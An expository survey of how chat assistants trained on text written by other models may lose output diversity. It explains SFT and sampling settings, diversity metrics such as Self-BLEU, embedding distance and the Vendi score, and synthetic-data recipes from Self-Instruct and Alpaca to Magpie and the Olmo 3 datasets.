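# Training chat assistants on conversations written by other models: loss of diversity, dependence on teachers, and what MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench show

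## Instruction tuning, teacher models and measures of diversity

A chat assistant is a language model that answers requests in conversation. Many assistants learned to do this from example conversations that another language model wrote, and researchers disagree about whether such training narrows what an assistant says. An assistant's answers are narrow if, for example, someone asks it for a metaphor about time in a hundred separate conversations and most of the answers say that time is a river.

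In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this test. They put the request 50 times to each of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that an earlier team had collected from 43 other models. Time was one of the narrowest of the twelve topics they tried, so this example makes the lack of diversity look somewhat worse than it is across topics. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a model that does the same may simply be reflecting the text it was trained on.

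The assistant's preference for rivers has several possible explanations. The text it learned from may have used rivers often, or the preference may come from the much larger body of writing on which the model first trained. Later training on people's preferences may also have removed the alternatives. Where a model has lost variety on other tasks, much of what it lost may have been mistakes.

### From base model to assistant

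A base model has learned one thing, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given the line "Write a metaphor about time", it may well carry on with a second exercise, because on a worksheet that is what comes next. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT, continues the training on requests paired with good responses. For a request $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the training procedure lowers the loss

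$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the request and the response so far. This is the average negative log-probability of the response tokens. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One at 0.01 adds 4.6.

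With unlimited data, SFT would reproduce the spread of responses in its source. If whoever wrote the responses chose "river" 80 times in 100, the expected loss is lowest when the model also gives "river" a probability of 80%. Real fine-tuning falls short of this ideal because a dataset often holds only one response per request, and the model may train on it many times. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models that had memorized their examples too closely produced substantially less diverse outputs than normally fine-tuned ones in all three model families it tested.

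Preference training usually follows SFT and uses judgements of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these judgements train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and the assistant then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes a now common sequence of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. SFT trains a model to match a body of text, but preference training trains it to raise a score, which it can do by giving the best-liked answer every time. Developers often, but not always, add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

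People originally wrote the example responses in SFT datasets, which was slow and expensive. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations they had generated with an OpenAI model for under $500. Model-written datasets have since grown much larger. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that one branch of the open model family Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The model that writes the text is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student.

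The terms "teacher" and "student" come from knowledge distillation, an older method that gave the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. A single example therefore showed how likely the teacher was to produce its second choice. Most chat assistants have instead been trained by imitation, in which the student sees only the finished text. If the teacher responds to a request with a metaphor about rivers, that one response doesn't show whether it would write about rivers 51% of the time or 99%. The student can learn this only from many samples, or from many similar requests.

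### Drawing answers from a model

How varied an assistant looks depends on its training and also on how one draws answers from it. At each step the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly the draw favours the top scores:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

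A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a model gives "river" a probability of 0.8 and "thief" 0.2 after "Time is a", a temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of "river" to about 0.91, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.67. With a full vocabulary, high temperatures also make nonsensical tokens more likely to be sampled.

Top-p sampling guards against those by keeping only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. If "river" has a probability of 0.80, "thief" 0.12, "sculptor" 0.05 and "candle" 0.03, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the first two, so "sculptor" will never appear at that point in the sentence, however many times the request is repeated.

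The 2,150 answers mentioned above come from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), which made the time metaphor a standard example. They sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, and several later studies kept those settings so that their figures would be comparable. Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so their diversity scores are not directly comparable with those from the other studies, even where the measure is the same.

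### Three things called narrowing

The river example shows a loss of variety in the answers to a single request. To measure this variety, one makes the same request many times and checks how much the answers differ. In most of the literature, "output diversity" means this kind of variety. A large fall in it caused by training is called "diversity collapse".

A model can also lose variety across requests. One can check for this by collecting answers to many different requests and looking for repeated themes, openings or arguments. An assistant might tell ten different jokes when asked ten times and still begin every essay the same way. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) makes the general point that, in dialogue models, varied answers to each request do not guarantee variety over the whole set of requests. Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding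 the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety both within and across requests and found that RLHF lowered both.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish similarity between models from repetition within one model, and regard similarity between models as the more serious problem. In one of their cases, two Qwen models, both from Alibaba, answered a request for a self-help motto with the same nine words. Either property can occur without the other. If one model always uses the metaphor "river" and another always uses "thief", each repeats itself, but their answers have nothing in common. Two models that draw on the same long list of metaphors both give varied answers, yet their metaphors wouldn't distinguish one model from the other.

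Recent models do in fact show the two moving in different directions. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared releases from five open-weight families between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of content and form. Distances between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the measures and shrank on 17 of those. Distances between different models changed on 21 and grew on 14. So the models came to repeat themselves more while, on most counts, growing less like one another. (The comparison does not hold model size or architecture constant, so it cannot say why.)

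A single diversity score for a pool of answers from many models would not separate variety within each model from variety between models. Schaeffer and colleagues use three scales from ecology to distinguish them. Alpha diversity is the average variety within each model, beta diversity is the variety among the models' average answers, and gamma diversity is the variety of the whole pool. Training on a teacher's text could affect alpha and beta diversity differently. For example, training many students on one teacher might make them resemble each other, lowering beta diversity, even if each student stayed as varied as the teacher.

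### Measuring wording, meaning and claims

Take four answers to the metaphor request: "Time is a river" three times over, and "Hours are thieves" once.

The simplest measures count strings of words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. The four answers contain eleven two-word runs, of which five are different, so they score 0.45. Longer texts reuse common phrases, which lowers the ratio, so researchers often use a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which compares the count with the number expected if words were drawn at random from the vocabulary. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the overlap between a text and a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU, as *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, scores each answer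 against the others and averages the results, so a high value means the answers repeat one another.

Neither measure can detect a paraphrase. Both would count "Time is a river" and "The years flow downstream" as fully different because they share no words. The error can be large. When Karouzos and colleagues had models write stories, the Olmo 3 reasoning model used more varied language than the base model but told more similar stories. Its EAD score was higher (0.80 versus 0.23), while its score on a measure of difference in meaning was lower (0.20 versus 0.54).

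That second measure was mean embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. The mean distance is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers. For simplicity, we can treat the answer about thieves as wholly unrelated to the three about the river. Three of the six pairs then have distance 0 and three have distance 1, so the mean is 0.5.

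Answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ, which makes raw similarity scores hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different requests, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor written for the same request would therefore score about 0.7, because they share a topic, length and tone. Jiang and colleagues treated 0.8 as a sign of strong convergence, which is only slightly above this baseline. However, their answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some of the convergence is real.

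Embedding similarity only partly matches human judgments of how similar two answers are. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and, separately, in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings, compared with 0.606 for a method that used the same embedding model but matched the answers sentence by sentence. The correlation between embedding similarity and the form ratings was 0.140, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Embedding similarity barely reflected whether an answer used a list or headings, which readers noticed at once.

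Two answers can also have similar embeddings but make opposite claims, as "the policy worked" and "the policy failed" probably do. To detect such contradictions, Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, used a classifier that decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A contradiction scores +1, an implication −1 and a neutral pair 0. In our example, the three river answers imply one another and the thieves answer is neutral towards them, so the scores of the six pairs add up to −3.

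The method suits opinions and factual claims better than metaphors, which rarely contradict each other. It also cannot distinguish a range of views from inconsistency. On questions about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 reasoning model's answers still contradicted each other on balance after their embeddings had become more similar. The researchers could not determine whether this reflected a real range of positions or incoherence.

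### The Vendi score

The average distance between answers doesn't show how the distances are distributed. Our four answers have a mean distance of 0.5, but so would four answers that all differed from one another by exactly 0.5, and most people would call the second set more varied. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes the same problem with a program that generates molecules. The program ranked among the most diverse generators in the paper's comparison when measured by average dissimilarity, although it kept producing exact duplicates.

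Their remedy comes from ecology, where the diversity of a habitat is an effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has a diversity of ten, and one in which a single species dominates has a diversity only a little above one. To apply this to texts, one writes the similarity of every pair of answers into a table $K$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, divides it by $n$, and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, which are never negative and sum to 1. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the sample that lies along one independent direction of difference. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

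$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

For the three rivers and the thieves, the table holds a three-by-three block of ones, a single one in the far corner and zeros elsewhere:

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The entropy is $-(0.75 \log 0.75 + 0.25 \log 0.25) \approx 0.562$, and its exponential is about 1.75, so the four answers are about as varied as 1.75 unrelated answers. The score would be 1 if all four were identical and 4 if all were unrelated. The set in which every pair differs by 0.5 scores 2.93, so the measure distinguishes two sets that have the same mean distance.

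In practice the similarities usually come from embeddings, so the score shares their weaknesses. If the thief answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the river answers, as different ideas on one topic typically do, the score drops from 1.75 to 1.41 although the answers are the same. The score also gives little weight to rare ideas. With 99 river answers and one unrelated answer it is 1.06, barely above the 1 it would be with only river answers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to rare items, but most studies of assistants report the original.

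In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items in which only one property changed at a time: the number of kinds of item, how evenly the items were spread over the kinds, or how far apart the kinds were. Mean pairwise distance did badly enough that they advise against using it. The Vendi score was their second choice overall, behind graph entropy. No measure responded to just one of the three properties, so a falling score could mean that some ideas have vanished, become rarer or moved closer together. The ranking may not hold for studies of assistants, which tend to score between 16 and 50 answers to a request, because the natural texts in the test were very large sets of Wikipedia sentences.

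All the measures so far look only at the answers themselves. Random noise would score well on most of them, so Friedman and Dieng tell users to report quality alongside diversity. Another approach is to compare a model's text with a reference collection. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) compute two such scores in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*: fidelity, which is high when each piece of text lies near something in the reference, and diversity, which is high when the text covers the reference evenly. Noise would score low on fidelity. For open-ended requests to assistants, the natural reference would be answers from people, but these have become hard to get. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and left the data out.

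### Why perplexity is not a measure of diversity

Perplexity, which often appears next to these scores and is easy to mistake for one of them, measures how surprising a text is to a given model. It is $\exp(L)$, where $L$ is the SFT loss, the average negative log-probability per token. A bizarre sentence has high perplexity for most models, and a hundred copies of it have the same perplexity but no diversity.

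A model's perplexity on its own answers is a weak measure of their diversity. A model that has memorized four answers of 50 tokens each and picks one at random has a perplexity of $4^{1/50}$, or about 1.03, on its own output. With a thousand memorized answers, it has 250 times as many to choose from, but its perplexity rises only to $1000^{1/50}$, about 1.15, because the measure averages over all fifty tokens. Small uncertainties about wording occur throughout a text and can raise perplexity without adding ideas. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore measures the spread of a model's next-token predictions separately from the variety of its finished answers, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

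## How conversations are generated for training

A language model can write the user's turns in a training conversation, the assistant's turns, or both. The best-known recipes of 2022 and 2023 differ mainly in where the user's turns came from. In all but one of those described below, an OpenAI model wrote the assistant's turns. The conversations can lack variety because the requests cover too narrow a range, or because the answers include only part of what the teacher would have said.

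### Growing a dataset from seed tasks

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand, each with one answer. GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, generated the rest. A base model continues text, so they gave it a numbered list of eight tasks under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks" and had it continue from number nine. Six of the eight came from the handwritten set and two from GPT-3's earlier output.

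One of the handwritten tasks is to write an email turning down a job offer. It had about a one in 29 chance of appearing in any given list, where it might lead GPT-3 to generate other tasks that involve writing emails or letters. One task GPT-3 generated was to write a letter from a pet to its owner. A second prompt had GPT-3 decide whether a new task was a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers. The letter task wasn't, so a third prompt gave GPT-3 a fixed set of worked examples and had it write an answer.

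The job email was one of those worked examples, with blanks for "[Recruiter]" and "[Your Name]". The pet's letter also has blanks, for "[Owner]" and "[Number of Years]". GPT-3 could have learned to leave blanks from template letters on the web. But the same email was in the prompt for all 40,861 non-classification tasks in the dataset, so one person's way of writing an email could have influenced many of the outputs.

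A filter meant to keep the tasks varied added a new task to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing task was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths. If the pool already contains "Write a metaphor about time", the filter rejects "Write a metaphor about money", which shares four of its five words and scores 0.8. It accepts "Compare time to something in a single sentence", which scores about 0.15 but asks for nearly the same thing. The filter can therefore miss tasks that repeat an idea in different words. *SeRL* (2025) still uses the same threshold.

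Another rule dropped examples that had the same input but different outputs. This makes sense for classification, where two labels for one sentence usually mean that one is wrong. But a request for a metaphor can have more than one good answer, and under this rule the dataset never includes two answers to the same request.

The finished dataset had 52,445 tasks. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that the task, input and answer were all valid in 54% of cases, so some of the variety in this text came from errors.

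Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, reused the 175 seeds but replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions. GPT-3 had generated its own training data, whereas Alpaca used text-davinci-003's output to train a different model, LLaMA. The trained model's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to the short answers of text-davinci-003.

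### Real users and simulated ones

The most direct way to get realistic requests is to take them from people. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) was a LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. LMSYS filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality conversations, split long ones into pieces, and computed the training loss only on ChatGPT's replies, using the users' messages as context.

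Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baize* that such logs have their own bias, because people tend to share conversations when they like the answers. They also worried about privacy and copyright, so they had ChatGPT write both sides. Given a seed question from Quora or Stack Overflow, ChatGPT wrote the whole transcript in one pass. This "self-chat" produced 111,500 dialogues for about $100.

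In one sample, described as not cherry-picked, the seed is a question about a Google Play Store account that has stopped working. The simulated user asks how to fix it, and the assistant suggests checking the internet connection, clearing the app's stored data and reinstalling the app. The user then asks how to clear the data, whether this will delete anything, and what to do if it doesn't work. The last answer repeats the earlier suggestion to reinstall the app. Each follow-up question only picks up a phrase from the previous answer, and the user never mentions a phone model or an error message or reports having tried anything.

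The way a teacher is prompted can also change the text it supplies. When ChatGPT wrote the whole transcript in one pass, the assistant's answers were shorter than when it replied to one message at a time. For a later version, the team had a second ChatGPT rewrite the assistant's replies separately, and the average length of a turn roughly quadrupled for the Quora seeds.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, built the UltraChat dataset by having two separate ChatGPT instances converse, one as the user and one as the assistant. To get opening questions about the world, they asked ChatGPT for 30 broad topics, 30 to 50 subtopics of each, ten questions per subtopic, and ten more questions based on each of those. This would give 99,000 to 165,000 questions from the original 30 topics. Other opening lines were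 based on material from outside the model, either the 10,000 Wikidata entries that appear most often in Wikipedia articles or passages from a web corpus.

Ding and colleagues report that UltraChat had the highest lexical diversity of the eight datasets they compared, 74.3 against 42.8 for Alpaca. They computed that score within each turn and then averaged, so it measures the range of vocabulary within a turn but doesn't measure how similar the dialogues are to one another. On their measure of topic diversity, where lower is better, UltraChat and Alpaca were much closer (0.702 against 0.727). That measure averages over pairs of dialogues, which Su and colleagues advise against.

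When the simulated user was given only the conversation so far, it tended to start acting as the assistant, so the researchers added prompts that gave it a personality and restated its purpose. They also deleted its many thank-yous to make it more realistic.

More recent comparisons suggest that simulated users differ from real people in more than politeness. *SimulatorArena* (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine models, and found that models told to play the user were often wordier and politer than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), only 1% of the turns GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's turns. The simulated customers also tended to give a full name, email address and order number at once, where a real customer might just ask for help with a return. *TRACER* (2026) reports that simulated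 users built on Gemini and Doubao models nearly always lacked the typos, fillers and unfinished sentences of real users.

The studies disagree on some points. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated and real users wrote turns of similar length, but that politeness markers such as "please" appeared in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real users' turns. The assistant also used these markers more often with simulated users (52.0% of its turns) than with real ones (41.1%). This matters for training because the student learns to write the assistant's turns.

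All four studies covered newer simulators than those used to create Baize and UltraChat, so their percentages may not apply to those datasets. There is even less evidence about how simulators affect student models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) is, by its own account, the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's ability to work with people.

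### Making requests harder

*WizardLM* (2023) found few difficult requests among the real user conversations in ShareGPT and proposed Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrites requests to be more demanding. The method can start from a request as simple as "1+1=?" and picks one of six operations at random. Five make it harder by adding a constraint, deepening the request, making it more concrete, requiring more reasoning steps, or attaching complicated input such as a block of data. The sixth writes a new, rarer request in the same domain.

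The researchers began with Alpaca's 52,000 requests and rewrote them in four rounds, keeping the requests from every round, for a total of 250,000. Because Alpaca's requests were generated from the Self-Instruct seeds, all 250,000 derive from 175 tasks written in one laboratory. The rewriting adds difficulty much faster than it adds subjects. If every rewrite succeeds, a request has a 48% chance of going through all four rounds without being assigned the operation that writes a new request.

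If ChatGPT's reply to a rewritten request was under 80 words and contained "sorry", the pipeline discarded the rewrite and put the older version back. This removed garbled requests, but it also removed sensible ones that ChatGPT couldn't or wouldn't answer, so the dataset has fewer requests in areas where the teacher is weak or cautious.

### Letting the model write the request

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no seeds. Chat software puts one marker before each user message and another after it. *Magpie* gives only the opening marker to Llama 3 models already trained as assistants. A request normally follows that marker, so the model writes one. *Magpie* then feeds the request back in the usual way to get an answer. Repeating this with two models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, produced 4 million request-answer pairs.

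Somewhat surprisingly, this works, even for models that, like Vicuna, were trained with no loss computed on the user's words. The researchers suspect that the models learned the distribution of requests anyway, but leave the question open.

For a fair comparison, Magpie also ran Self-Instruct with the same 8-billion-parameter model and found that its requests mostly followed the patterns of the seeds. Magpie's requests depend instead on what the model predicts a user would say. More than half of the larger model's requests were for information. Sampling at higher temperatures made the requests noticeably more varied and slightly worse. In longer conversations, the smaller model sometimes failed to stay in the user's role, much as ChatGPT had in UltraChat.

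| Dataset | Who wrote the user's turns | Who wrote the assistant's turns | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, from 175 human seeds | GPT-3 | 52,445 tasks |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from the same seeds | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 pairs |
| Vicuna's ShareGPT data | people | ChatGPT | about 70,000 conversations |
| Baize | ChatGPT, from Quora and Stack Overflow questions | ChatGPT | 111,500 conversations |
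| UltraChat | ChatGPT | a second ChatGPT instance | about 1.5 million conversations |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT, rewriting Alpaca's requests | ChatGPT | 250,000 pairs |
| Magpie | Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 4 million pairs |

### One answer per request

These recipes do far more to vary the requests than the answers. They generally keep only one answer per request, and the way they sample it can make the student's training data less varied than the answers the teacher could produce.

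Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write its answers at temperature 0, which means always taking the most likely token. Magpie also generated answers at temperature 0, on the reasoning that the most likely token is the one most likely to come from the model's own training data. Suppose a teacher would compare time to a river in 80% of its answers at temperature 1. If "river" is the most likely word, the teacher will write it every time at temperature 0, and a student that copies this text will do the same, losing variety that the teacher still has.

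*WizardLM* sampled its answers at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, which is milder. In the earlier top-p example, a top-p of 0.9 raises the river's share from 80% to 87% by removing the two rarest metaphors. So some narrowing that looks like the teacher's influence may come from a sampling setting, which is easy to change.

Filters can then narrow the answers further. For one of their main datasets, Xu, Jiang and colleagues cut a million pairs from the larger Llama model down to 300,000. They dropped exact repeats, requests that an automatic rater rated poor, and answers that a reward model scored too low, then took the longest of the remaining answers. A good short answer, such as a one-line metaphor, would have had little chance of being kept. A student trained on the filtered data scored higher than one trained on 300,000 unfiltered pairs, but the scores measured the quality of answers, not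 their variety.

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) reverses the usual process by using passages from the web as answers and having a model write the request that each passage might be answering. The student then imitates the people who wrote the web pages, and the model's habits enter only through the requests it writes and the pairs it keeps.

### What open datasets contained in 2025 and 2026

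Developers now combine many of these sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists its datasets and the number of examples in each. Other models wrote essentially all the answers in the about 2.3 million SFT examples for the family's reasoning model. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote most of the mathematics and code answers. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote the chat and safety answers.

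About 62% of this dataset comes from collections that repeat the same problem with different solutions, up to 16 per problem. These collections all cover mathematics, science and code, where solutions may use different methods but should mostly reach the same result. The main chat collections make up only 4% of the data, and the report does not list them among those with repeated requests. A request with many good answers, such as one for a metaphor, is therefore likely to appear with only one.

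Olmo 3's ordinary chat model was trained on a separate set of 2.15 million examples. Of these, 302,406 use requests from WildChat, a log of real people talking to ChatGPT. The team kept these requests but replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Another 107,270 examples come from Evol CodeAlpaca, a coding set descended from the older recipes. OpenAI models wrote every part of 200,000 tool-use examples, including the user's messages and the simulated tools' replies. The set also keeps some older material, such as FLAN, a collection of language-processing tasks with handwritten instructions, which makes up about 4% of the examples.

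Models wrote the preference data as well. In the reasoning model's 200,000 preference pairs, the preferred answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The chat model's preference data includes 5,000 conversations that a model extended with its own follow-up requests. The report calls this method "self-talk", and it is closely similar to Baize's.

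These conversations amount to far less text than the base model is trained on. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the Olmo 3 family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used in the first stage of pretraining.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on a similar scale, with more than 7 million SFT samples. Of these, 2% came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a mode that reasons only briefly. NVIDIA also names GPT-OSS-120B as a source of step-by-step solutions in mathematics, code and science, and says that it filters such data aggressively. For the company's larger model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a stage after SFT in which the student learns from several specialised teacher models that the company trained for the purpose, which goes beyond copying finished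 text.

Smaller developers often reuse datasets that larger ones release. *EngGPT2* (2026) used an NVIDIA dataset written by DeepSeek and Qwen models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used Olmo 3's SFT and preference data for its experiments. *Typhoon-S* (2026), which describes a Thai model, used 200,000 examples from Tülu 3, an earlier open dataset that also supplied part of Olmo 3's data. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a Hebrew model, used both Tülu 3 and NVIDIA data, but its developers had GPT-OSS-120B rewrite the answers in the reasoning datasets. They also took the opening requests from 70,000 existing conversations and had GPT-OSS-120B write the remaining user and assistant turns.

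Models from unrelated developers can therefore share much of their training text. Sometimes they share the teacher's answers, and sometimes they share only the requests, which different teachers answered. If the models' answers are similar, this overlap is one possible cause, but a list of training datasets can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the requests.

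## The case that a teacher's text narrows the student

SFT makes a student's answers resemble its training text, and a teacher's text seems to be less varied than what people write. If so, a student trained on a teacher's text should give less varied answers than one trained on human text. The evidence for both premises is fairly good, but the experiment that comes closest to testing the conclusion gave mixed results.

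### What the student copies

For a single request, let $q(y)$ be the share of training answers that say $y$, and let $p(y)$ be the student's probability of saying it. The average SFT loss per answer, summed over tokens, is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The term $H(q)$ is the entropy of the training text and doesn't depend on the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise, so training lowers the loss only by moving $p$ towards $q$. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Here $q$ describes the text the teacher produced, which may be less varied than the text it could have produced.

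The SFT loss is high when a student gives low probability to text in the training data. The student gains nothing by keeping probability on answers that never appear there, since moving it to answers that do appear would lower the loss. SFT therefore tends to preserve the variety in the training text and reduce any other variety the student had.

Suppose a teacher compares time to a river with probability 0.5, to a thief with probability 0.3 and to a sculptor with probability 0.2. A developer generates training text at a temperature of 0.7, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results:

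$$(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2) \;\to\; (0.57,\ 0.28,\ 0.15)$$

A top-p of 0.8 then drops the sculptor, because the river and the thief already have a combined probability of about 0.85. In the finished text, 67% of the metaphors are rivers and 33% are thieves. The effective number of metaphors, calculated as in the Vendi score and treating the three as unrelated, falls from 2.80 to 1.88. A student that copied this text perfectly would never mention a sculptor. If the student were also run at a temperature of 0.7, the river's share would rise again, to 74%.

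A long answer involves many such choices, and the losses multiply. With ten independent choices like this one, the teacher's own probabilities would give as much variety as about 30,000 equally likely answers, while the training text would give as much as about 550.

Real students don't copy their teachers perfectly. They have already learned metaphors in pretraining, often see only one answer per request, and train for only a few passes, so a student may still mention sculptors after training on text that doesn't mention them. We can use the argument to predict which way the student will move, but not how far.

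A student can also become narrower than its training text. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of variety in supervised fine-tuning to neglect of rare patterns in the data and forgetting of prior knowledge. Both could also happen with human-written answers.

An experiment suggests that SFT exaggerates common patterns even in human-written text. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, fine-tuned two small models on comments that experienced schoolteachers had written on pupils' essays. Questions appeared in 27% of the schoolteachers' comments but in 41.5% of the models'. The models also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the schoolteachers did, and relied on stock lines such as "Why is this relevant?" To test whether a teacher model's text narrows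 its student, one therefore has to compare that student with a model trained on human text, not only with people.

### How varied a teacher's text is

Tan and colleagues also compared human writing with the output of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models wrote mathematics problems for school units and comments on pupils' essays. The human text consisted of 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 schoolteachers. Across the two tasks, the models' output scored 78% higher than the human text on Self-BLEU and 51% higher on embedding similarity. The comparison included only problems and comments that met a basic standard of quality, so errors are unlikely to explain much of the greater variety in the human text.

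The models mostly wrote more of the type of problem that people already wrote most often. About 49% of the human problems asked pupils to compute something, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Problems that asked pupils to analyse a piece of reasoning, or to connect two representations such as an equation and a graph, each made up less than 1% of the models' output. A low temperature also makes common outputs more common, but these models ran at a temperature of 1, so sampling a teacher at that temperature would not be enough to make its text as varied as people's.

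Part of the gap in mathematics may come from the instructions. The curriculum's writers wrote problems for particular lessons, whereas the models were given the same summary of the whole unit each time. When the researchers requested 20 problems at once, the embedding similarity of Gemini's problems fell from 0.54 to 0.34, close to the human figure of 0.35. But across the models, 64% of the problems were still computation problems. A better prompt can therefore make a teacher's text much more varied by one measure while leaving most of its problems the same type.

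### One teacher, several teachers or people

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2026) has the most direct comparison of students. It uses Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests with human-written answers, a tenth of which were set aside for testing. Schaffelder and Gatt had models write new answers to the other 13,500 requests. In the single-source sets, one Llama 3.1 model answered every request. In the multi-source sets, four models of similar size, including one Llama, each answered a quarter of the requests. All the models wrote at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. These settings would keep the sculptor in the earlier example but reduce its share from 20% to 15%.

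The students were the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct. Each was trained for three passes over one set of answers using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

Schaffelder and Gatt first compared the training texts. On a scale based on Self-BLEU, where higher means more varied, the human answers averaged 89, and the twelve models' averages ranged from 76 to 86. However, this score measures repetition within an answer, and longer answers have more room for repetition. The models' answers averaged 243 tokens, about three times the human average of 79.

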